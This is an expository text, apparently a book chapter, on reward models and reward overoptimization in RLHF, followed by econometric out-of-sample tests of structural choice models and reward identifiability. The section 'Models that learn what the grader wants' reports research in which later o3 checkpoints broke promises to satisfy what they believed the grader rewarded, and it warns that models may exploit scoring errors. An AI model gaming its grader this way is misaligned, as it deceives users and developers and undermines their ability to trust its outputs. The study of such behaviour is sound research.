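ZipRecruiter's managers could see that a recommended price of $6,292 was far outside the data. It is harder to tell when a chatbot's answers have moved outside the data, because answers don't lie on a single scale as prices do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons of answers to estimate a model of people's preferences, called a reward model, then train the language model to give answers with high estimated value.

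### A logit model of choices between answers

To collect the data, developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The standard reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

This is the multinomial logit formula for two options, with r in place of V. If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A. The main difference from the earlier logit models is that a neural network computes r from the prompt and the answer, whereas Train's BART model added up a few recorded attributes such as fare and travel time.

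Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods produce answers unlike the ones people compared. They also tend to favor answers that the reward model overrates, as with prices chosen for their predicted revenue.

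### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large model's score as the "true" score of the results.

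They measured how far optimization had moved a language model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. If π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after optimization,

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

averaged over prompts. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give 1 percent of the time has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of KL and found that these curves fitted the true score:

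best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (made-up values for best-of-n), the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
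| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the curve still fitted well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

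One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one the small reward model scored highest was "A sponge," with a true score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the reward model scored much higher than the sponge but whose true score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. The pattern for a single question is erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

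Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the estimated score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers with estimated scores 2 points above the mean then have true scores that average 1 point above it. The gain is smaller than predicted, as it was for the firm choosing among ten prices, but answers with higher estimated scores are still better on average. The true score falls only if the errors grow as answers become more unusual. For instance, longer answers may have been better in every comparison people made, so the reward model gives them higher scores even where the extra length no longer helps.

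### Whether the curves hold for current models

The language models of 2022 were much weaker than today's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer ones. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They wanted to know how the highest attainable true score depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 study had not pinned down. Their theory predicts that the gain is roughly proportional to

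√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the data. A developer who allows less wastes some of the data, and one who allows more risks overoptimization.

The predicted dependence on data fitted the peak scores closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, so the firmer finding is that returns to more data diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the true scores, which a developer with only the reward model doesn't have.

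The decline also occurs with newer training methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a version in which a second language model, the judge, compares new pairs of stories throughout training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the "true" ratings. With one kind of judge, the 8-billion-parameter language model peaked around training step 130 of 460, while the two smallest peaked near the end. In the 2022 study, a larger language model did not peak noticeably earlier, but that study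 measured distance rather than training steps.

But many runs never clearly declined. The six highest-rated configurations all peaked within the last 40 or so steps, so longer training might have improved some of them further. Loosening the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point also raised the peak true rating, from 357 under the tightest setting to 1,122 under the loosest. The true rating can still rise and then fall, but developers can't use the 2022 coefficients to predict when a current model will peak.

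### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ from those the language model writes during training. A benchmark is a held-out sample from one set of conditions, like the held-out clicks developers use to score recommenders.

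How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it depends on the optimization method. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require the model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, which uses the reward model to choose among answers from the starting model. High scores were helpful but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. Its results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well.

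*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear failure. It compares two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and uses each to train the same language model. It also uses Gemini 3 Pro to check how often a correct choice came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a kind reply to an upset user but give the reply's bullet points as the reason.

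| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks, % | 74.1, 87.9, 65.2 | 74.7, 88.5, 65.1 |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, % | 40.0, 20.1, 36.9 | 59.0, 36.7, 62.4 |
| Language model after training | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so neither the benchmarks nor the reward showed that a collapse was coming. A plausible explanation is that the reward model made the right choices for the wrong reasons, since a language model can learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder. Comparing two reward models can't establish this, because they also differ in size and training. However, Lai and colleagues trained other reward models to give the right reasons as well as the right choice, and these produced better language models.

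Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be worse to train on. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated language model in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap in peak rating was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, was also better to train on than a later version with 82.3 percent accuracy.

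The two studies may be describing the same problem. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for correct verdicts. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, but so did its share of correct choices with wrong reasons, which went from 40.0 to 46.9 percent on one benchmark.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the seven-out-of-eight result suggests. The model that supplied the true ratings was a verdict-only judge from the same family, so its preferences may have been similar to those of the other verdict-only judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line, and human readers probably would not have rated them as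 highly.

### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Instead of r(y), training maximizes

r(y) − c · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where c sets the strength of the penalty. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true score was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Correcting for a known bias may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a penalty on length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

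Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −c · log(average of exp[−r(y)/c])

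If three reward models score an answer 3, 3 and −3, the average is 1. At c = 1, the formula gives −1.9, so the one low score outweighs the two high ones. The result approaches the average as c grows and the lowest score as c shrinks.

None of these rules helps if all the reward models make the same mistake, which is likely when they are trained on the same comparisons. This may be why *UMM-RM* (2025), in its survey of ensemble methods, cites work that stresses diverse reward signals.

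Fresh human comparisons address the problem more directly, because people can judge the unusual answers that training has produced. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to k rounds of training, with a new reward model in each:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the true score. If the developer also trains further, the formula implies that the highest attainable score rises in proportion to the number of rounds, so four rounds would allow four times the score of one. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the researchers expected it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

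Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. Training too far pushed the true score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at large distances. Some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, so the gains diminished sooner than the formula implies. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original language model each time worked best. Models that continued from an overoptimized version had trouble recovering.

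Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores did little better than using the newest model alone. Using the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models. These were still very small models, with at most 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds could differ for current models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

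### Near-identical answers and the wrong winner

Because reward models use the logit formula, they also assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which failed in the red and blue bus example. Near-duplicates are much more common among answers than among buses, since there are many ways to write the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can lead a reward model to score the answer that most people like less higher than the one they like more.

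Suppose 60 percent of people want a detailed answer and 40 percent want a short one. They choose among two nearly identical detailed answers and one short answer. The detailed answers split their supporters and get 30 percent each, while the short one gets 40 percent. To match these shares, a logit model must score the short answer log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher than each detailed one. Training then favors short answers, although most people prefer detailed ones. If people had compared one detailed answer with one short one, the detailed answer would have won 60 to 40 and the model would have ranked them correctly.

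Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the people choosing between answers and picked an informative one about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70 percent of new choices correctly. When each training question instead offered one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy on new pairs fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The formula implies this result because 70 percent split among three informative answers is about 23 percent each, less than the short answer's 30 percent.

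The experiment used a single question, but the argument applies wherever people choose from a longer list, for example when a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies. Standard training on pairs largely avoids the problem, but it can still affect pairwise methods that use the language model's own probability of an answer as that answer's score. If there are 10 ways to write the answer that 60 percent of people prefer and 100 ways to write the other answer, matching the pairwise choices makes the model give the preferred answer only 13 percent of the time.

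Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove every problem that a third option can cause. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a trained model gave the answer that most people preferred when there were two possible answers, but switched to the other when the researchers added a third. For example, suppose that of 100 people, 55 rank three answers B, R, G from best to worst, 40 rank them R, G, B, and 5 rank them G, B, R. B beats R 60 to 40, but R beats G 95 to 5, while B beats G only 55 to 45. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, R wins most often and gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. A model trained to maximize that score would give R, although 60 percent of people prefer B to R.

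### Models that learn what the grader wants

Much recent training uses graders other than reward models fitted to human choices. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, such as a set of tests that a computer program must pass. Many graders follow fixed rules and are not estimates of anyone's preferences. Whether the grader is a reward model or a set of rules, a language model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its users or developers want.

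*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

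A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied in strength between evaluations.

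This experiment bears on how far the overoptimization curves can be trusted, though it doesn't test whether a reward model predicts human choices. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could find and exploit scoring errors faster than the curves imply.

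## How often the tests pass and why they fail

The tables in Todd and Wolpin's survey list 24 studies that combine a model of people's decisions with an experiment or a reform. They mark 12 of these models as tested out of sample. Researchers still used 11 of the other 12 to evaluate hypothetical policies.

Four of the 12 tests, on housing, childcare, credit and contraception, show how much a single verdict can hide.

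### Housing vouchers and childcare subsidies

Galiani, Murphy and Pantano (2015), in *Estimating Neighborhood Choice Models*, held out the Boston families with unrestricted rent vouchers and estimated their model on those with restricted vouchers or none. An earlier draft gives these results for 194 held-out families:

| | No voucher, actual | Restricted voucher, actual | Unrestricted voucher, actual | Unrestricted voucher, predicted |
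|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families who moved, % | 35 | 71 | 61 | 58 |
| Families who used the voucher, % | – | 47 | 58 | 58 |
| Poverty rate in their neighborhood, % | 33 | 21 | 27 | 28 |
| White residents in their neighborhood, % | 36 | 47 | 38 | 40 |

In three of the four rows, the held-out families fell between the two groups used for estimation. Taking the midpoint between those groups would have predicted the poverty rate exactly, but its prediction of the share who moved would have been off by 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the model.

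The model correctly predicted use of the unrestricted voucher, which was harder to predict because it was higher than voucher use in either group used to estimate the model. However, the model predicted that only 39 percent of families with restricted vouchers would use them, when 47 percent did. It therefore overstated the difference in use between the two vouchers, at 19 percentage points instead of 11.

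Rodriguez's model of New Hope, the Milwaukee program that subsidized earnings and childcare, did less well. In an earlier draft of *Understanding the Effects of Workfare Policies on Child Human Capital*, the model predicted that the program would raise childcare use among families with young children by 18 percentage points, close to the measured 20. But it predicted eight extra hours of work a week, twice the measured four, and overstated the rise in consumption by an even larger factor. A forecast of no effect would have been at least as accurate for both hours and consumption.

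Rodriguez argues that these errors don't undermine the main conclusion about childcare, because extra income has little estimated effect on children's skills in the model. But the experiment could not test that estimate.

### Village credit in Thailand

*A Structural Evaluation of a Large-Scale Quasi-Experimental Microfinance Initiative* (Kaboski and Townsend, 2011) studies a program that gave each of nearly 80,000 Thai villages one million baht (about $24,000) to start a village bank. Every village received the same amount, so households in small villages gained more credit than those in large ones, and the paper uses that difference to measure the program's effects.

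In their model, households have uncertain incomes, can borrow only up to a limit, and can invest only in projects of a fixed size. They estimated the model on data from before the program. They then relaxed the borrowing limit in each village until the model predicted 950,000 baht of new loans, which is what the village banks lent on average in the first year.

The table compares the predictions with the measured effects. The figures for investment and default are calculated for a village with average new credit of 9,600 baht per household.

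| | Year 1, measured (standard error) | Year 1, predicted | Year 2, measured (standard error) | Year 2, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra consumption per baht of new credit, baht | 1.39 (0.39) | 1.10 | 0.90 (0.39) | 0.73 |
| Households investing, points | +6.0 (2.3) | +5.4 | −0.2 (2.3) | +3.5 |
| Households in default, points | −4.8 (2.3) | −8.6 | +6.1 (2.3) | −0.2 |

The consumption forecast is impressive because a simpler theory would have been far off. Households that could already borrow freely and treated the new credit as a windfall would have spent only the interest on it, about 0.07 baht a year for each baht of credit. In Kaboski and Townsend's model, some households borrow to spend more immediately. Others spend more without borrowing because they no longer need to save as much for emergencies.

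The model failed to predict the second year's rise in default and predicted almost none of that year's faster income growth. In formal tests, however, the predicted and measured effects did not differ significantly for any outcome, because the estimates were so imprecise.

The model forecast some outcomes well even though a formal test on the pre-program data had rejected it, mainly because it understated how much incomes vary and assumed that households save and borrow at the same interest rate. Choi's welfare models, by contrast, had an excellent fit but forecast poorly.

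### Contraception in Mozambique

Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, tested a prediction about beliefs. They interviewed women in southern Mozambique who were married or living with a partner and did not want to become pregnant in the next two years. The women placed dried beans on a grid to show how likely they thought various outcomes were. Forty percent underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception.

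At the end of the interview, the women heard that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among those who had thought their own risk was lower, the average estimate rose by 23.5 percentage points. The share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model predicted that a change in beliefs of this size would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

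The two numbers are close, but they measure different things, and people don't always do what they intend. The forecast also used the measured change in beliefs as an input, so it did not test whether the model could predict how women would respond to the information itself.

The study also had no control group, because it compared the same women's answers before and after they heard the information. Some women may have changed their answers to please the interviewer. Miller and colleagues checked for this by comparing how beliefs related to intentions before and after, since insincere answers should distort the later relationship. They found no sign of it among the women who had underestimated the risk. Asking the women a few months later whether they had started using contraception would be a stronger test.

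### Eight passes in twelve tests

Each study gets one result in the count below, however many outcomes it predicted. A study passes if the researchers reported that its main predictions were close to what they measured. It is mixed if some were close and others were far off, and it fails if most were far off.

The results come from the original studies where possible, because the survey has some inconsistencies. For example, its table lists the treated group as held out in the study by Leite and colleagues, but its text describes both groups as used for estimation. The survey also reports that the Thai program cost a third less than cash transfers of equal benefit, whereas Kaboski and Townsend found it cost 30 percent more than its benefits were worth.

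| Test | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| School attendance under PROGRESA | Pass | Attendance predicted better than the subsidy's effect |
| School attendance in Mexico and Ecuador, static model | Pass | Only some effects matched well |
| Indian teachers' attendance | Pass | Held-out group helped to choose the model |
| Mexican families' spending on food | Fail | Benchmark not randomized |
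| Canadian earnings supplement | Mixed | Success in one province depended on a borrowed parameter |
| Welfare reforms in Minnesota and Vermont | Fail | Too few new applicants in Minnesota's treatment group |
| Low welfare benefits in Texas | Pass | Forecasts judged only "plausible" |
| Higher welfare benefits in Quebec | Pass | Some men in the estimation data already received them |
| New Hope subsidies | Mixed | Estimation used data on treated families |
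| Boston housing vouchers | Pass | Estimation used families with another kind of voucher |
| Thai village credit | Pass | Second-year default and income growth missed |
| Contraception in Mozambique | Pass | Predicted use compared with stated intentions |

That makes eight passes, two mixed results and two failures. A stricter rule would require a model to predict the measured effect on the same outcome, under conditions absent from the estimation data, and to do better than a forecast of no effect. It would also require that the held-out data were not used to choose the model. Of the eight passes, only the housing study clearly meets this rule. The Thai study meets it for consumption but not for default, and the other six become mixed or impossible to judge.

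### Why the record looks better than it should

Researchers may be less likely to publish failed tests. Suppose they run 16 tests and eight pass. If they publish every pass and half of the rest, the record will show eight passes in 12, as in the table. Readers can't tell from the published studies whether this has happened. One of the two failures, on food spending, appeared in a journal, but the survey still cites the other, Choi's study, as a working paper.

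Most of the passes came from researchers testing a model they had developed for the purpose. The researchers who reported the two failures were both testing a widely used model, so they had less to lose from a bad result.

Hindsight can also help a model pass, even when the researchers are honest. Kaboski and Townsend had already measured the Thai program's effects in a companion study and found several puzzling. They estimated the model's parameters on earlier data, but they chose its features knowing which results it would have to explain. Data mining adds to the risk when researchers can see the held-out results. Todd and Wolpin suspect that data mining is widespread because researchers can't easily foresee which specification will fit.

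Forecasts made before the new conditions began have a weaker record. RAND predicted more than twice as many switches to the new military pension as occurred. Boston's school forecasts clearly beat a simple rule in only one of two grades. The Swedish merger simulation predicted the average price closely but got the market shares wrong. ZipRecruiter's model predicted revenue at its new prices to within a dollar. By the same rules, these results count as one pass, two mixed results and one failure, though four cases are too few to establish a lower success rate.

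An inaccurate model can also pass because the measurements are imprecise. The PROGRESA experiment's estimate for girls' attendance had a standard error of 4.6 points, so a model that overstated the true effect by 5 points would fail a conventional significance test only about one time in five.

Weaker benchmarks may also help models pass. Five of the 12 tests (food spending, Texas, Quebec, Thai credit and contraception) had no randomized comparison. Four of these five passed, compared with four of the seven that used a randomized experiment. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think better experiments would raise the pass rate.

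### Evidence from larger sets of tests

Studies that apply the same method to many cases are less prone to selective reporting, because the researchers report every case. They also reveal consistent errors, such as overpredicting price changes after mergers and underpredicting diversion after hospital closures. The models' predictions were often informative, but they needed correcting before anyone relied on the exact numbers.

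Applying estimates in a new place adds another source of error. One firm's retirement estimates worked almost as well at a second firm, but Google's route models did worse outside the region they came from. Some models can't be used elsewhere at all. For example, the Boston housing model has a separate constant for each neighborhood, so it can't predict where families in the experiment's other cities would live.

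Methods that don't estimate preferences have had similar trouble. Todd and Wolpin describe research that began in 1986, when Robert LaLonde tested whether standard statistical methods could reproduce the results of a randomized job-training experiment by comparing trainees with similar people from national surveys. The estimates varied too widely to be useful. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later came much closer to the experimental results by matching each trainee with similar non-trainees, but Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that this success depended heavily on which trainees the analysis included.

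These methods had an easier task because they only had to measure the effect of an existing program. They worked better when both groups came from the same survey and the same local labor market, and when the data covered what led people to join the program. Poor data can cause either approach to fail, so a failure to predict behavior does not always mean that preferences are especially hard to estimate.

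Many models in travel research and other fields are never tested. The 12 untested models in the survey came from studies that already had an experiment or a reform to test against. In some of those studies, though, data from one group alone could not have identified the whole model.

### What went wrong in the failures

Galiani and Pantano point out that most structural models assume both that the researcher has correctly described what people want and that people choose the best way to get it. A forecast can fail because either assumption is wrong, but it can also fail when both are right. The table sorts the main errors by their most likely cause.

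| Cause | Examples | Does it count against the preference estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed | Food spending after Mexican mothers received payments | Yes, for the new policy |
| A motive or cost was missing or guessed | Walking to BART, retiring at 65, switching military pensions, searching for work in New Brunswick | Yes |
| The formula for substitution was wrong | Patients' choices after hospital closures | Yes |
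| The inputs were wrong | Boston's school applicants, walking times to San Francisco buses, Dutch life expectancy | Only if the error also affected estimation |
| The choice set was wrong | Transit routes in Amsterdam, recommendations that users never saw | Only if the error also affected estimation |
| Other people or firms responded | Swedish aspirin prices, doctors who moved after Superstorm Sandy | Usually not |

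Several of the largest errors occurred because models left out a motive. These errors are also the hardest to prevent, because the omitted motive often affects behavior only under the new policy.

Clear cases of changing preferences are rarer. Pathak and Shi gained little from refitting their Boston models, the old Amsterdam estimates still predicted well, and even the Mexican food result may reflect a shift in bargaining power within households.

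Preferences can also appear to change because of how researchers measure them. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Christian Belzil, Julie Pernaudet and François Poinas, who estimated how much high school students valued loans and financial aid, first from a survey about going to college and then from an experiment in which the same students chose between cash and future aid. The two sets of values were inconsistent. A model estimated from either source could therefore fail to predict choices in the other, even if the students' tastes had stayed the same.

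### When a wrong input distorts the preferences

An error in the inputs or the choice set does little harm to the preference estimates if it affects only the forecast, and the researcher can correct it and run the model again. The error does more harm if it was also present during estimation, because the estimated preferences then shift to compensate for it.

Suppose that working women like part-time and full-time jobs equally, but only a quarter of them can find part-time work. Half of that quarter will choose it, so 12.5 percent of all the women will work part time. A logit model that assumes everyone has both options will fit this share perfectly by concluding that most women dislike part-time work:

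V(part time) − V(full time) = log(12.5 / 87.5) = −1.95

Suppose that a subsidy raises the value of part-time work by 1. The model predicts that the part-time share will rise to 28 percent, but the share will rise only to 18 percent because most women still can't find a part-time job. A similar problem may explain the implausible fixed cost of working in Choi's welfare model.

The Dutch retirement forecast had the same problem. The version based on official life tables used them in both estimation and forecasting, so mistaken assumptions about how long people expected to live could distort the estimated value of leisure or future income. Replacing the life tables only in the forecast would not correct those estimates.

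### When other people respond

A model can describe each person's preferences correctly and still miss how other people's reactions affect the options each person has. In an experiment in two Danish counties, newly unemployed people who received extra help with their job search found work faster than the control group. But Todd and Wolpin report that the control group did worse than people in similar counties without the program, probably because its members were competing for jobs with those who got help.

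In that case, the experiment overstates the benefit of helping everyone. A job-search model that exactly matched the measured difference between the two groups would pass its test but would wrongly forecast the effects of a national program unless it included competition for jobs.

Limited capacity can have a similar effect. In a randomized experiment in Chile, parents who received information about local schools chose schools with higher test scores. Claudia Allende, Francisco Gallego and Christopher Neilson then simulated giving the information to every family and found that a lack of places at the better schools could greatly reduce the gains. Parents would want the same schools as in the experiment, but a smaller share of their children could get in.

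### Narrowing down the cause

Most studies report only the total error, so assigning it to a cause takes judgment. For example, Lenox Hill Hospital may have received more patients than predicted because they followed their doctors there, or because of the logit formula, which also underpredicted diversion in other cities.

Rerunning the forecast with the actual inputs and then refitting the model can narrow down the cause of a failed forecast, as in Boston. The inputs should include any prices and travel times that resulted from other people's responses. But refitting can show where an error is without explaining it, as it did for people who walked to BART.

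## What a passed test says about conditions far from those tested

A model that correctly predicts behavior after one change can still be a poor guide to the best policy under quite different conditions. Rewards that fit equally well under the tested conditions can lead to different predictions elsewhere, and a search for the highest predicted value tends to find options whose value the model overestimates. Researchers usually apply their models beyond the policy they tested, on the implicit assumption that a correct prediction shows the model has captured what people want. Todd and Wolpin used their schooling model to design a new payment schedule, and the best price according to ZipRecruiter's model was about 16 times the highest one tested.

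### Different rewards behind the same behavior

Suppose a driver can leave home by the coast road, which leads to a harbor town, or by the inland road, which leads to a market town. The driver takes the coast road on 86 percent of trips. One explanation is that they value a visit to the harbor town at 2 points. If the visit comes one step after the choice of road, and the weight δ on the future is 0.9, the coast road is worth 1.8 points. The logit formula gives exp 1.8 / (exp 1.8 + 1), or 86 percent. Another explanation is that the driver gets 1.8 points from the coast road itself and doesn't care which town they reach. This also gives 86 percent, so observing more trips on this map can't distinguish the two explanations.

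The highway department then reroutes both roads, so that the coast road leads to the market town and the inland road to the harbor town. A driver who likes the harbor town will now take the coast road on 14 percent of trips, while a driver who likes the coast road itself will still take it on 86 percent.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a general way to produce equivalent rewards, now known as potential-based shaping. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a to

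R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + δ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best course of action stays the same because the added terms cancel over a whole trip, except for −Φ at the starting point (taking Φ as zero at the end), so every plan from that point loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, may alter the best course of action unless the researcher assumes more about the environment.

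In the example, let Φ be 2 at the harbor town and zero everywhere else. Shaping then moves the town's whole value from the visit to the trip there, so the trip earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the visit earns 2 − 2 = 0.

This does no harm if the researcher recalculates the bonus for the new map, because the bonus is for reaching the harbor by any road. The mistake is to record it as a property of the coast road. That description was just as accurate on the old map, where the coast road always reached the harbor, but on the new map it gives 1.8 points to a road that no longer goes there.

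Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a given pattern of logit choices on a fixed map. With P(a | s) for the observed choice probabilities, they are

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + v(s) − δ · E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the situation. Setting v to 2 at the harbor town gives the driver who likes the town, and setting it to 0 there gives the one who likes the road. There is one free number for each situation, so a model with 712 road links, the size of the Shanghai taxi network, would have 712 of them if nothing else restricted the rewards.

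*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) stresses that how much this ambiguity matters depends on the use. A city forecasting next month's traffic on the same roads can use either explanation of the driver's behavior. To forecast traffic after the rerouting, it needs to know which explanation is right, which is why Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Lucas's critique.

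### Which policy changes the data can settle

Economists face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, but some forecasts are the same under all the equivalent rewards. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which forecasts these are.

Their simulated example is a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost to operate, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers can't estimate all three amounts from the firm's choices alone, so they usually set one to zero. The table compares the true model with two that make such an assumption. All three models fit the firm's existing behavior exactly. The percentages are the firm's chance of entering when demand is weak.

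| | True model | Assumes no scrap value | Assumes no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| No subsidy, % | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Subsidy of 0.9, % | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost, % | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |

The models agree about the fixed subsidy because the forecast depends only on the difference in total value between operating and staying out. The researcher can infer that difference from the firm's choices and add the subsidy, which is a known amount. But a subsidy of 10 percent of the entry cost is worth 0.9 in the true model and 11.35 in one of the others, and it amounts to a small tax in the third. All three models could therefore pass a test on a fixed subsidy and still produce very different forecasts for a proportional one.

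The problem also arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two versions of a model of how American farmers use land. The first version assumed that some costs of switching between uses were zero, and the second estimated those costs from land prices. Both versions predicted the same increase in cropland from a 10 percent rise in crop returns. But for a change resembling a fertilizer tax, the first version predicted more cropland and the second predicted less.

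The data are generally enough to predict the effect of adding a preset amount to an option's value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues classify the bonuses designed for Indian teachers as this kind of change. The data are also enough to predict the effect of removing an option, as long as the consequences of the remaining options don't change. Predicting the effect of adding an option is harder, because the new option's value has to be a weighted average of the values of existing options. Train in effect made a stronger assumption when he gave BART the constants he had estimated for buses.

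Without further assumptions, the data generally don't identify how people would behave if the same actions led to different outcomes, as in the rerouting example. The same is usually true of how one group would behave if it had another group's preferences.

"Identified" means that the data and the model's assumptions together give a single answer, which may still be wrong. The hospital closures removed an option, yet every model underpredicted how many patients would go to the hospitals that gained the most. The identification result treats the distribution of the random terms as known. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the researcher's assumption about that distribution affects a forecast twice, first when the researcher estimates the model and again when they solve it under the new policy.

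### Learning from several environments

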